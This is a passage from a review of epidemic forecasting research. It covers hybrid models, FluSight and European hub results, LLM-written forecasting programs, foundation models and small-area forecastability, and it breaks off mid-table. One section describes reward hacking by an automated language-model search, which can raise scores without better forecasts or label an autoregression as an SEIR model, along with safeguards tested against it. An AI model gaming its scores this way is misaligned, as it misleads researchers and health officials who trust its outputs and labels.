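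Massey and colleagues also warn that the model's estimates of unobserved quantities, such as current infections, can be strongly biased in areas with low population density. They do not measure this bias, and they did not score forecasts for France's 101 departments, although the public dashboard showed department-level estimates. A likely cause is that the model infers infections from critical-care admissions, which are rare. If one infection in 200 leads to critical care, one admission implies 200 infections and three imply 600. The equations don't include chance, so the model can fit two extra admissions only by raising transmission.

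### Neural networks that estimate the transmission rate

If a neural network supplies β, the modeller does not have to specify how it changes. Su, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, show that obvious ways of combining networks with epidemic equations often fail:

- A network that learned the rates of change for itself fitted the training period almost perfectly but forecast badly, even when it had complete data on susceptible, infectious and recovered people.
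- Training a network to reconstruct the past as well as predict the future did not fix this.
- Penalising a network for departing from the SIR equations worked on simulated SIR epidemics. It failed when immunity waned and the network had data only on infections.
- Using fixed equations with rates from a network worked on a simulated epidemic with waning immunity, but missed the later waves in real influenza data.

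The EpiNode model first separates the infection curve into a slow trend, a seasonal cycle and a remainder. It extends the trend as a straight line, repeats the seasonal cycle and replaces the remainder with its average. Neural networks convert these three series into rates of transmission, recovery and loss of immunity, and compartmental equations calculate infections from those rates. Much of the information about the future therefore comes from simple statistical extrapolation.

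Su and colleagues compared EpiNode with other models on four simulated epidemics and on influenza-like illness in a group of southeastern US states. These are some of the errors, measured as root mean squared error:

| Model | Simulated epidemic with changing rates | Real influenza-like illness |
|---|---|---|
| EpiNode | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| KAN-ODE (neural network, no epidemic equations) | 0.056 | 0.021 |
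| ARIMA | 0.818 | 0.022 |
| LSTM | 0.131 | 0.022 |
| EINN (neural network trained to respect epidemic equations) | 0.025 | 0.030 |

EpiNode did best on all five datasets, and on the real data its error was less than half that of the next-best model. EINN also did very well on the simulated epidemic, which followed the same equations, but it did worse than ARIMA on real influenza data. Adding epidemic equations to a neural network therefore does not guarantee an improvement on real surveillance data.

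EpiNode's advantage on real data needs a stronger test. The main result comes from one forecast origin and covers roughly the last 47 weeks of a three-year series. The researchers tuned EpiNode for each dataset but left the competing models at their default settings. They did not compare EpiNode with a forecast that repeats the previous season, although EpiNode uses such a repetition internally. It was also less accurate in two other US regions with more irregular epidemics, and epidemics in small areas are usually even more irregular. EpiNode gives no prediction intervals.

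EpiNode's estimated rates are less informative than its forecasts. Su and colleagues report that the estimated rates fall within the true ranges, but the model confines them to preset ranges. In the simulation with changing rates, EpiNode got the direction of change right 67% of the time for transmission, but did no better than guessing for recovery (51%) and loss of immunity (41%). A hybrid model can evidently forecast a curve well without identifying what drives it, so a health department should not use these rates to judge whether a policy worked.

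### Matching recent data to simulated outbreaks

The synthetic method of analogues avoids estimating the rates altogether. An older method of analogues searches past epidemics for periods that resemble recent weeks and forecasts from what happened next. That is impossible for a new disease, so Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*, replaced the historical records with simulations:

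1. Simulate many outbreaks with SIR models whose R0 ranges from about 1.1 to 19.2. Join some of them into several waves and add noise.
2. Cut the simulated curves into short segments. The final library had 18,387.
3. Compare the week-to-week changes in the latest five weeks of real data with the start of each segment.
4. Take the 4,422 closest segments and use the median of what followed as the forecast.

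The library can contain outbreaks with the same recent growth but different values of R0, and the forecaster does not have to choose between them. However, the "closest" segments make up almost a quarter of the library, so the forecast is probably a cautious average rather than one based on a few close matches. To get a range, Murph and colleagues used a negative binomial distribution whose spread depended on the method's recent errors.

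They tested it on COVID-19 cases in US states from August 2020 to March 2023, using the data available on each date. It had a better average WIS than 76% of the models in the US hub, each compared on the forecasts both had made. The flat baseline also beat most of the hub's models for the states, so this result is only modest evidence of skill. More convincingly, the method also outperformed at least half of the ten models that had roughly matched or beaten the baseline. Its prediction intervals contained close to the intended share of outcomes over the whole period, which was rare among case forecasts.

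Murph and colleagues note that they developed the method retrospectively and could see how well it did on real data, although they chose its main settings using only simulations. Running it for every county would require little computing, since 23,068 forecasts took about 15 minutes on 50 processors. A county library would need much more random variation than SIR curves with modest noise provide, including outbreaks that die out by chance.

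### Training neural networks on simulated epidemics

Simulations can also provide the varied training examples a neural network needs, including any number of new variants taking over. Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, trained transformers without any COVID-19 data and tested them on COVID-19 cases in US states. One transformer was trained on about two million examples from other respiratory diseases, others on about nine million simulated examples, and another on all of these examples.

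Training on simulations alone gave better forecasts than training on the other real diseases alone, and training on both gave the best. This order mostly held when the researchers made the training sets equal in size, so the number of examples did not explain it. They also trained a classifier to distinguish real respiratory data from simulations. It labelled over 90% of the COVID-19 examples as simulated, so the simulations probably resembled COVID-19 more closely than the older diseases did.

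Four of the eight versions had a lower relative WIS than the hub's ensemble between July 2020 and December 2021. Two of the four needed only case counts. The other two forecast each variant separately, using genetic data that would have arrived too late to use in real time. But all eight used final data, and Osthus and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the pandemic may have influenced the simulator.

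Influpaint applies a similar idea to influenza with a diffusion model, a type of network mostly used to generate images. Lemaitre and Lessler (2026), in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, treat a season as a picture with 52 weeks along one side and the 50 states and Washington, DC, along the other. The brightness of each point represents hospital admissions. The network learns to remove random noise from such pictures, and can then turn pure noise into a plausible season. For a forecast, the modellers supply the weeks already observed and the network fills in the rest. They repeat this 512 times to get a range of forecasts.

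Their 1,240 simulated seasons came from mechanistic influenza models, while surveillance provided only 20. They compared four training mixes over two seasons:

| Training data | Total WIS | Compared with the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| 30% surveillance, 70% simulated | 647,816 | – |
| 70% surveillance, 30% simulated | 704,939 | 8.8% worse |
| Surveillance only | 707,704 | 9.2% worse |
| Simulated only | 724,125 | 11.8% worse |

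Here, 20 real seasons were more useful for training than 1,240 simulated ones, the opposite of the COVID-19 result. This is probably because the real data came from influenza itself, whereas the COVID-19 forecasters had real data only from other diseases. The exact proportions of real and simulated data matter less than the table suggests, because Lemaitre and Lessler trained one model per mix and reached each percentage by repeating the same 20 real seasons. Some simulations were projections for 2024–25, so training on them could have given the model information about the 2023–24 season it was tested on.

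Influpaint's real-time record in CDC's FluSight programme is more mixed than these retrospective results:

| Season | Rank by average WIS | Rank by relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Not reported | 10th of 17 | 36% | Not reported |
| 2023–24 | 24th of 27 | 20th of 27 | 29% | 72% |
| 2024–25 | 1st of 36 | 11th of 36 | 15% | 53% |

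Influpaint's relative WIS improved from 1.10 in 2023–24 to 0.71 in 2024–25. Eleventh is probably its fairer ranking for 2024–25, because relative WIS adjusts for missed forecasts. But its 50% intervals were far too narrow and contained only 15% of outcomes. In a retrospective test of the same season with final data, they contained 51%. The algorithm had changed in the meantime, but the revised data may also have contributed. Influpaint treats the latest count as exact, so if late reports raise that count by 10%, all 512 versions of the season started too low. Lemaitre and Lessler say the model does not yet handle reporting delays.

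epiFFORMA, the method in *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting*, also uses simulated outbreaks. It learns from them how much weight to give each model in an ensemble, based on the shape of the recent data, and it was more accurate than equal weighting for several diseases. *Reservoir* (2026) describes a large simulated dataset and reports that public health agencies in several countries now use Mantis, a forecasting model trained entirely on it. This shows that such a model is practical, but is little evidence of its accuracy in a small county.

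### When transmission structure is worth adding

Transmission equations are most useful when they add information that an area's own counts lack. In New York, including the number of cases nearby improved warnings of an outbreak's start. In France, COVIDici included the delay between infection and critical care, which may be why it compared better at four weeks than at two. Simulations gave the COVID-19 forecasters examples of epidemics unlike any in their historical data. Even the separate New York models mostly beat a forecast averaged from similar outbreaks, although that forecast had the advantage of drawing on all seven, including later ones.

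Added structure is much less certain to help when modellers have to estimate it from the same few counts. EpiNode could not recover the rates of recovery and immunity loss even from simulated infections, and critical-care admissions in a sparsely populated French department provide little information about current infections. A county modeller can reduce the problem by taking travel flows from a census. The links between counties may still spread noise, so the modeller should use past data to test how they affect forecasts, and score forecasts of onset separately from forecasts of outbreak size.

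## Has any type of model come out ahead since the pandemic?

No type of model has come out consistently ahead. In ten seasons of US influenza forecasts and two years of European COVID-19 forecasts, the differences between statistical, machine-learning and mechanistic models were mostly small or changed over time. The best entry of the 2025–26 influenza season was Google's, which combined forecasting programs that a language model wrote. Those programs used a variety of methods, so the result is better evidence for building models automatically than for any one type of model. Almost all of this evidence concerns states and countries, not counties.

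### Ten seasons of influenza forecasts

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) compared statistical, mechanistic, machine-learning and hybrid models, and found that no type did consistently better from 2021–22 to 2024–25, when FluSight teams forecast hospital admissions. From 2014–15 to 2019–20, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models. In those earlier seasons, teams forecast influenza-like illness, a measure based on patients' symptoms rather than laboratory tests.

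The other types may not have caught up with statistical models, because the target changed from symptoms to admissions and the score changed at the same time. Hines and colleagues scored the earlier seasons by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a forecaster gave to the actual outcomes. A forecaster who gave three outcomes probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10% would score about 0.22. For the later seasons, they used relative WIS on the logarithmic scale. Statistical models could have lost their lead because admissions behave differently from symptoms, or because the two scores reward different things, even if no other model improved.

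The lack of a consistent difference is also weak evidence that the types are equally good, because one season provides only a few models of each. Hines and colleagues used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether one group tends to rank above another. If a season has five statistical and five mechanistic models, there are 25 possible pairs with one model of each type. The statistical model would have to rank higher in at least 23 of those pairs for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test would usually miss a moderate advantage.

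The labels also make it difficult to compare types of model. According to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the agency assigned types mainly by searching each team's description for keywords. "SEIR" or "compartment" marked a model as mechanistic, while "random forest", "neural" or "Bayesian" marked it as artificial intelligence and machine learning. A model that matched neither list was labeled statistical by default, and a model could have several labels. By these rules, UMass-MechBayes, the Bayesian compartmental model that did well on COVID-19 deaths, would count as both mechanistic and machine learning. CDC asked teams to check their labels and used the labels only for reference.

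Two other patterns in the ten seasons are clearer than any difference between model types. CDC's ensemble was among the top performers every year. Teams that had taken part for more years also tended to be more accurate, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. Practice probably helps, since teams learn how Christmas and late hospital reports distort the data. But teams with poor results may also drop out, which would produce the same association even if no team improved.

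### Model structure in the European COVID-19 hub

Sherratt and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, used a regression to compare types of model while adjusting for how hard each target was to forecast. Without that adjustment, a type of model that forecast mainly in quiet weeks would get a flattering average. The researchers took 181,851 predictions of cases and deaths that 47 models submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub between March 2021 and March 2023, and scored them by WIS on the logarithmic scale. In outline, the regression treats each score as a sum:

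score = effect of the model's structure + effect of forecasting one place or several + difficulty of that country at that time + effect of the epidemic's current phase + effect of the horizon + effect of the individual model.

The categories of model structure were agent-based, mechanistic, semi-mechanistic (representing transmission only in part), statistical and other. Some structures appeared to do better than others before the adjustment, but there was little systematic difference between them afterwards.

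This is better evidence than a plain ranking, but it does not prove that structure is irrelevant. Although there were an enormous number of predictions, a comparison of structures depends on the number of models, and there were only 47 across five categories. Suppose two categories have nine models each, and scores vary by about 20% between models in the same category. The difference between the two averages then has a margin of error of about 18%, so a real advantage of 10% could easily go undetected. Sherratt and colleagues acknowledge the small number of independent models and say their adjustment for difficulty was probably incomplete. They also found a lot of variation between models that their regression did not explain.

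Models that forecast only one country did slightly better than models that forecast several. A team working on one country may know when its laboratories close or its government changes the testing rules, and can adjust for that. Pooling data still has benefits, because a model of thirty countries has more examples to learn from, but it probably draws on less of this local knowledge. Sherratt and colleagues call the signal weak, and a result from country-level forecasts is little evidence of whether a county should have its own model.

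### The 2025–26 influenza season

In its latest evaluation, CDC scored 39 of the 53 participating models, leaving out those that submitted less than 75% of the required forecasts. Google's entry ranked first, according to Shamsi (2026) in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*. CDC's own ensemble came seventh. The baseline repeats last week's figure, and only 12 of the 39 models, including the ensemble, beat it in all 50 states, Washington, DC, and the nation as a whole.

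Admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. The ensemble's 95% intervals missed both the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. In 2023–24, its 50% intervals similarly missed the increase in November and the decline in January. Combining many methods has evidently not solved the difficulty of predicting turning points that made COVID-19 case forecasts so poor.

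Seventh place is low for this ensemble, which only one model beat in 2023–24. One season isn't enough to tell whether individual models are now improving faster than their median.

The leading model has also changed from year to year, so a health department that adopted each season's winner for the following year would not have been using the next winner. In 2023–24, the leader was UMass-flusion, which draws on several sources of influenza data. For 2024–25, Delphi's *season summary 2025* lists PSI-PROF, from the company Predictive Science, as the best-scoring influenza model, although Influpaint had the best average WIS before adjustment for missed forecasts.

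FluSight tests models on states, so a good ranking doesn't guarantee accuracy in counties or cities, where forecasts need separate tests. Models may do worse in smaller places, since in the 2023–24 season they generally had better relative WIS in populous states such as Texas and California than in less populous places such as Alaska and Puerto Rico. CDC scored that season on the logarithmic scale and relative to the baseline, so the size of the counts alone doesn't explain the difference.

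### Forecasting programs written by a language model

Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, describe the system behind Google's entry. It automates the work of a modelling team, which normally writes a program, tests it on past seasons, changes something and tests it again. The procedure runs roughly like this:

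1. Researchers supply the forecasting task, past data and a score to improve. They can also supply an idea, such as a method from a scientific paper.
2. A language model writes a complete forecasting program.
3. The system runs the program on past weeks and scores its forecasts.
4. A search procedure chooses one of the programs written so far, and the language model rewrites it to try to improve the score.
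5. The system scores the new version, adds it to the collection and returns to step 4.
6. After many rounds, an ensemble combines the forecasts of the resulting models.

The programs form a tree, in which each rewritten version branches off from the one it came from. Always rewriting the current leader could leave the search stuck with small variations on one idea. The original version of the system therefore used a rule adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, which also gives a chance to programs that the search has rarely tried. In its simplest form, such a rule picks the program with the highest value of

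score + c × √N / (1 + n),

where N is the number of rewrites so far, n is how many of them started from this program, and c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. Here a higher score is better. Suppose N is 16 and c is 0.1. A program with a score of 0.90 that the search has already rewritten seven times gets 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. A program with a score of 0.80 and only one rewrite gets 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00, so the search works on that one next.

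The language model's programs are not reliably good. Aygün and colleagues introduced the system in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) and tested it on past COVID-19 hospital admissions. They started some searches from existing methods, some from combinations of methods and others from ideas proposed by AI research tools. Nine of the generated models did worse than the hub's baseline. The system's strength is that it can write and test many programs and discard the bad ones.

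### The retrospective result and the real-time one

In Aygün and colleagues' test, the best program's average WIS for 52 US states and territories in 2024–25 was 25.9, against 29.1 for the CDC hub's ensemble, an improvement of 11%. But the program used the final data, whereas the hub's teams had only the figures available each week. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, reanalysed the forecasts and concluded that this difference explained virtually the whole gain.

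They grouped the forecasts by how much the health authorities later revised the latest count that the hub's teams had seen:

| Later revision of the latest count | Share of forecasts | Google's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Google's forecasts and the ensemble's were equally accurate where the latest count was hardly revised. Google's advantage was largest where the ensemble had worked from badly wrong figures. A single forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounted for 28% of the total difference, probably because reports are often late over the holidays. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for about 20%, though some of those nine may fall on that same date.

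An 8% advantage in the second group seems large for revisions of at most 5%, so Google's program may still have had some real advantage there. But when Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by the number of admissions added or removed, the advantage was only 2% across all the forecasts with revisions of ten or fewer, which made up 61% of the total. They regard matching the ensemble as impressive in itself, which is fair, since the ensemble combined the work of many expert teams.

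This kind of search is also unusually prone to tuning on the test period because it tries so many programs. If luck moves each program's score by about 5%, the best of 1,000 equally good programs looks about 16% better than it is. The language model's training data may also include information about the season it is forecasting. Only a test on future weeks rules out all of these problems.

Google ran that test in 2025–26 by submitting its system's forecasts to the hubs in real time. Martinson and colleagues report that its ensemble consistently matched or outperformed CDC's hub ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious chest infections in babies and older people. Bracher and Funk, who had criticised the earlier result, confirm that it topped the leader board for all three diseases. They point out that the method had changed substantially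 since then and now combines many programs instead of selecting one. That should help, because the best program in a search often owes part of its score to luck, and combining programs tends to cancel this out.

The RSV result may be the most relevant to small areas and new diseases, because the system performed well despite having few past data on RSV. Martinson and colleagues argue that the need for expert labour limits how many places anyone can forecast, and that an automated system could produce forecasts for smaller areas. This is plausible, because few county health departments could pay a modelling team. But automation does not reduce the role of chance in a county with ten cases, and the real-time results so far are not for counties.

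### Safeguards against gaming the score

An automated search can raise its score without producing better forecasts, a problem AI researchers call reward hacking. Martinson and colleagues tested two safeguards against it on past data.

They found that optimising errors on the logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking. One reason may be that large states dominate the ordinary score. Suppose California has 2,000 admissions and the program predicts 2,200, while Wyoming has 10 and the program predicts 12. The language model then makes a change that moves the forecasts to 2,180 and 14:

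| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| California, error in admissions | 200 | 180 |
| Wyoming, error in admissions | 2 | 4 |
| Total on the ordinary scale | 202 | 184 |
| California, error on the logarithmic scale | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Wyoming, error on the logarithmic scale | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Total on the logarithmic scale | 0.28 | 0.42 |

The change improves California's forecast only slightly and doubles Wyoming's error. The search would still keep it on the ordinary scale but would reject it on the logarithmic scale. The case for using the logarithmic scale should be even stronger for county forecasts, because county populations differ more than those of states.

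The other safeguard is an automated judge that checks whether a program still follows the scientific theory it is supposed to implement. If researchers ask for an SEIR model, the easiest way to improve its score might be to keep the compartment names but calculate the forecast with an autoregression. The forecast could be good, but a modeller who used the program to estimate the effect of closing schools would get a meaningless answer. Without such a check, researchers could also learn very little about a program from the label "mechanistic".

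Google's first place is therefore hard to count as a win for machine learning over other types of model. A language model wrote the code, but Martinson and colleagues describe the resulting models as methodologically diverse. The result is more consistent with the finding that experienced FluSight teams do better. Experience partly consists of trying many things and keeping what works, and an automated search can do much more of that before a season starts.

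### Germany's 2024–25 season

A smaller hub in Germany is a useful comparison because its teams also worked in real time. In *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany*, Schienle and colleagues (2026) evaluated eight models of weekly visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and weekly hospital admissions for severe ones. The authorities revised both measures after publication, so the forecasters combined their models with a nowcast.

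Most models beat simple benchmarks, and the forecast ranges generally contained about the right share of outcomes. Most differences from a forecast that repeats the last value were statistically significant once the researchers included separate forecasts for each age group. That significance may be somewhat overstated if the test treats age groups as independent, because the same wave affects all of them.

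The models did worse on the peak. Many predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For severe infections, some predicted a downturn in late January, but it came in mid-February. US COVID-19 models mostly made the opposite error, predicting continued growth past the peak. The German models probably differed because they could learn from past winters. Suppose admissions peaked at 100 in late January one year and in mid-February another, and that in each year they were at 50 in the week the other year peaked. The average is 75 in both weeks, which is lower and flatter than either season. A model that predicts something close to this average will put the peak too low, and too early when the wave is late.

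The German ensemble was among the best forecasters but, unlike ensembles in earlier projects, did not consistently outperform the individual models. It included only eight models, so the potential benefit of combining them was smaller than in the large COVID-19 hubs.

### Pretrained time-series models

Since the pandemic, companies have also developed foundation models for forecasting. Developers train such a model once, on a huge collection of time series from many fields. It can then forecast a new series from its recent history, without further training. This is appealing for small areas, which have too little data to train flexible models of their own.

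*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these, TimesFM and Chronos-2, against 13 other models on 40 collections of epidemic data. The collections cover eight diseases, including COVID-19, dengue, influenza and measles, and most consist of series for states, provinces or similar areas. For weekly data, the models forecast 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead. The other models included boosted trees, random forests, LSTMs and transformers, all trained directly on the epidemic data.

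The two foundation models, TimesFM and Chronos-2, had the lowest typical errors at every horizon. TimesFM was best at the longest horizon, with an average rank of 2.21 among the 15 models, and Chronos-2 was best at the other two. They did not differ significantly from each other, but most of the other models were significantly worse. Boosted trees, random forests and a simple linear model were competitive at short horizons and often beat the more complex neural networks.

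The foundation models' advantage was less reliable on short series with many zeros, which are typical of small places. Conventional machine-learning models sometimes did better on these series, particularly at short horizons. The foundation models did better on diseases with regular patterns, such as influenza, than on mosquito-borne diseases such as dengue, whose outbreaks are more abrupt.

These results are promising, but the test was easier on the foundation models than a hub would be:

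- Panja and colleagues left the other models at their default settings and gave them 24 past observations at a time. For weekly data that is less than half a year, so those models could not look back to the same week of the previous season.
- They included no compartmental model and no standard autoregression, although an autoregression was hard to beat in several COVID-19 comparisons.
- The naive forecast repeated the last observation, and 19 of the 40 collections are daily. If the last day was a Sunday with few reports, the naive forecast predicted a month of Sundays.
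- They scored single numbers rather than ranges, from a fixed forecast origin. Of the 21 COVID-19 collections, 12 end in 2023 or 2024, after the largest waves.
- All the data are public and end by mid-2024, so some of them may have been in the foundation models' training collections.

Panja and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including that their study gives no ranges and tests no models that use epidemic equations. Submitting forecasts to a hub in real time would address most of the rest, and would take little effort because nobody has to train the model.

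### Why seasonal influenza is an easier test

Influenza has returned in most winters, so a forecaster can narrow the range of a forecast by combining the current trend with data from the same stage of earlier seasons. Suppose a state has 100 admissions in a week in early December. Extrapolating the recent trend gives a forecast of 400 a week in four weeks, with a 95% range of about 100 to 1,600. In past seasons, admissions usually doubled over the four weeks from this stage, which gives a forecast of 200, with a range of 100 to 400. If the two sources are independent and the forecaster weights each by its precision on the logarithmic scale, the combined forecast is 230, with a range of about 120 to 420.

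There were no past seasons of COVID-19 in 2020, and the forecaster would have had to publish the wider range. Past seasons especially help machine-learning models because they provide training examples. They also make it easier to check a model before using it.

FluSight's record is consistent with this explanation. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), by Mathis and colleagues, covers the first two seasons in which teams forecast hospital admissions. Only six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, when the target was new and the pandemic had just disrupted influenza's usual pattern. Twelve did the next year. By 2023–24, the baseline beat only nine of the contributed models. The set of teams also changed, so more past data may not fully explain the improvement. Still, the 2021–22 result resembles that of the COVID-19 case forecasts,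 where seven of 22 models beat the baseline for the states.

People's behaviour also matters less in an ordinary influenza season. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* argues that social and political dynamics are a more fundamental obstacle to forecasting than noisy or late data, and that they affect major outbreaks of new diseases more than seasonal outbreaks. Governments rarely close schools or restaurants because of seasonal influenza, so a transmission rate estimated in December is more likely to hold in January.

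Success in FluSight is therefore only limited evidence that a model would forecast the next pandemic well. A model that relies heavily on past winters could do worse than a simple trend if an epidemic does not follow the usual seasonal timing. The current influenza season may provide a mild test. In late October, ABC News' *Flu hospitalization rate at highest level for this time of year* (2026) reported that the US rate, though still relatively low, was the highest for that point in the year since the 2010 season. Models based on the usual timing will have to distinguish a season that is early throughout from one that only started early.

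## How small an area is worth forecasting separately?

For influenza, a metropolitan area of more than about 250,000 people is worth forecasting separately, at least for the next week or two. In the one large test, forecasts from local data were clearly more accurate than forecasts from state data. The test left out smaller areas. A smaller area's own data are more relevant to its hospitals than the state's data, but chance causes more of the week-to-week variation, so below some size a forecaster does better to rely mainly on data from a wider area.

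### Relevance against noise

Suppose influenza accounts for 4% of emergency department visits in an area, and the state's share typically differs from the area's by one percentage point. A forecaster who uses the state's figure for the area will then be wrong by about one point. The area's own figure avoids that error but varies by chance. If the true share is p and there are n visits in the week, the standard deviation of the reported share is

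√(p(1 − p)/n).

If 1% of residents visit an emergency department each week, these are the typical errors in estimating the area's true share, in percentage points:

| Residents | Visits a week | State's figure | Area's own figure | Best weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 250,000 | 2,500 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best weighted average gives the area's own figure 21% of the weight in the smallest area, about half in the middle one and 87% in the largest. In this example, the state's figure is better than the area's own for areas with fewer than about 40,000 residents. The real threshold could be higher, because influenza spreads through households and schools, so visits cluster and a small area's share varies more than the formula implies. It could also be lower if small areas tend to differ more from their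 state than the example assumes.

### Local and state data in 173 areas

In *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States*, Kim and colleagues forecast influenza's share of emergency visits in 173 health service areas (HSAs) with more than 250,000 people each, across 31 states. For every area, they made one forecast from its own data and another from its state's data, and scored both against what happened in the area. Both forecasts came from the same set of boosted trees, trained on all the areas and states together, so they differed only in their input data. The researchers refitted the trees every week from October to March in each season from 2022–23 to 2024–25.

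| Weeks ahead | Areas where local data gave the better WIS | Average reduction in WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals, local data | Coverage of 95% intervals, state data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 39.2% | 90.5% | 59.0% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 19.6% | 83.3% | 61.4% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.1% | 60.8% |
| 4 | 69.4% | 6.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% |

The advantage was large at one week and small at four. By the fourth week, the local median was closer to the outcome in only 53% of areas, so most of the remaining advantage came from better ranges. Those ranges were still too narrow, as the 95% intervals contained only 72% of outcomes.

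State data did badly because local epidemics can differ greatly from the state's. Some areas peaked more than five weeks before or after their state, and some peaks were higher or lower than the state's by a factor of up to 2.8. In 2023–24, the area around Des Moines peaked nine weeks before Iowa as a whole.

Local data helped most in areas with a small share of their state's population, especially highly urban ones, and in states with many metropolitan areas. Kim and colleagues used these patterns to estimate the gains for every HSA with more than 250,000 people, and found the largest in states such as California and Texas and in parts of the Southeast. Population share matters partly because a small area has little effect on the state average. Suppose influenza accounts for 6% of visits in one area and 2% in the rest of the state. If the area has 60% of the state's visits, the state figure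 is 4.4%, 1.6 points below the area's. If it has 5% of them, the state figure is 2.2%, 3.8 points below the area's.

The comparison probably overstates what a health department would gain, because few officials would apply a state forecast to their area without adjusting it. Suppose the state's share is 4% this week and is forecast to be 5% next week. In an area where the share is already 6%, the unadjusted forecast would predict a fall while the epidemic was growing. An official could instead apply the state's predicted growth of 25% to the local figure, which gives 7.5%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that officials may make this kind of adjustment and that the study did not test it.

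Their results suggest that the adjustment would recover much of the difference. The average WIS of the state-based forecasts rose only from 0.57 at one week to 0.93 at four, while the local forecasts' average almost tripled, from 0.30 to 0.85. The state-based forecasts were already poor at one week, probably because they started from the wrong level. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they replaced the trees with a flat baseline, which does not try to predict a trend, so much of the benefit seems to come from knowing the area's latest figure.

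The test was also retrospective. To forecast 2022–23, for example, the researchers trained the trees partly on data from the next two winters. This helped both the local and the state-based forecasts, so it affects their accuracy more than the comparison between them.

Kim and colleagues excluded areas with fewer than 250,000 people because their data were noisier. In smaller areas the local curve differed more from the state's, but they could not tell how much of that was a real difference and how much was chance. They set this limit before forecasting, so the results do not show that local forecasting stops working below it.

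### Measuring how forecastable an area is

White and León asked whether some places and seasons are harder to forecast than others, whatever the method. They measured this with forecastability, a quantity they calculate from the data alone.

Any series of weekly or daily numbers can be written as a sum of waves. Slow waves describe the rise and fall of a season, and fast ones describe jumps from day to day. The spectral density, f(ω), gives the share of the series' variation at each frequency ω. Spectral entropy, H, measures how evenly the variation is spread over the frequencies:

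H = −∫ f(ω) × log f(ω) dω,

where ω runs from −π to π and the shares add up to 1. Forecastability is then

Ω = 1 − H/log(2π).

Pure random noise has the same amount of variation at every frequency, so its entropy is log(2π), the highest possible, and its Ω is 0%. A series with one regular wave has an Ω close to 100%.

A simplified calculation with only eight frequencies shows what intermediate values mean. If each frequency has an eighth of the variation, the entropy is log 8 and forecastability is 0%. If one frequency has half the variation and the other seven share the rest equally, forecastability is 20%. Real epidemic series have similar values. For California's influenza admissions, forecastability ranged from 19.5% in 2021–22 to 41.6% in 2017–18.

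White and León calculated the forecastability score for influenza and COVID-19 hospital admissions in US states and the whole country in 2022–23 and 2023–24. It rose with population for both diseases in both seasons. For COVID-19 in 2022–23, it was 10% in Idaho and 30% for the nation, and over that range the hub ensemble's log-scale WIS fell from 0.26 to 0.14. The ensemble's advantage over the baseline also grew with forecastability in every case. The fitted lines imply that relative WIS is about 0.10 to 0.23 lower at a score of 30% than at 10%. Forecastability also rose with population across California's counties. Small places tended to have scores of about 10% whatever the disease, and White and León suggest that forecasts for them may need an explicit warning.

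The relation with population was weaker for the share of emergency visits than for the number of admissions. Only two of six combinations of disease and season showed a significant increase with population, both for COVID-19. A share may therefore be the better target for a small area. But this comparison covered only states and the nation, and even Wyoming has more than half a million residents. The share still varies by chance when a county's hospital sees only 100 patients a week.

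Forecastability also depends heavily on how the researcher prepares the data. White and León's main results use a seven-day total recalculated every day, so each value shares six of its seven days with the next. With ordinary weekly totals, the scores were lower and the relation with population was significant in only one of the four combinations. Adding up admissions over 28 or 56 days raised the score further, although a hospital has little use for a forecast of a 56-day total. White and León think larger populations score higher because adding up more patients reduces noise, not because the disease spreads differently there.

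A good forecast can still be possible when the score is low, because the measure uses only the series itself and leaves out information such as neighbouring areas' cases or an estimate of a new variant's advantage. It also describes a completed season, and seasons with high peaks tended to score well even though forecasters do worst around turning points. A health department could use scores from past years to judge which of its areas have usable data, but not to tell whether next week will be hard to forecast.

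### Why local data can help while models lose to the baseline

Most teams' COVID-19 case forecasts did worse relative to the baseline in small counties, which seems to contradict the success of local influenza forecasts. But the two results answer different questions, and both can be true of the same county. Suppose these are the average scores there:

| Forecast | WIS |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees using state data | 1.00 |
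| Boosted trees using the county's data | 0.55 |
| Flat baseline using the county's data | 0.50 |

Local data reduce the trees' score by 45%, but their relative WIS is still 1.10, so repeating the county's last weekly figure would have worked better. This suggests using the county's data with a simpler method. In the 173 influenza areas, the trees generally beat both the flat baseline and an automated ARIMA model, so larger areas can support a more flexible method.

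The areas and targets also differ:

| Evaluation | Comparison | Target | Size of areas |
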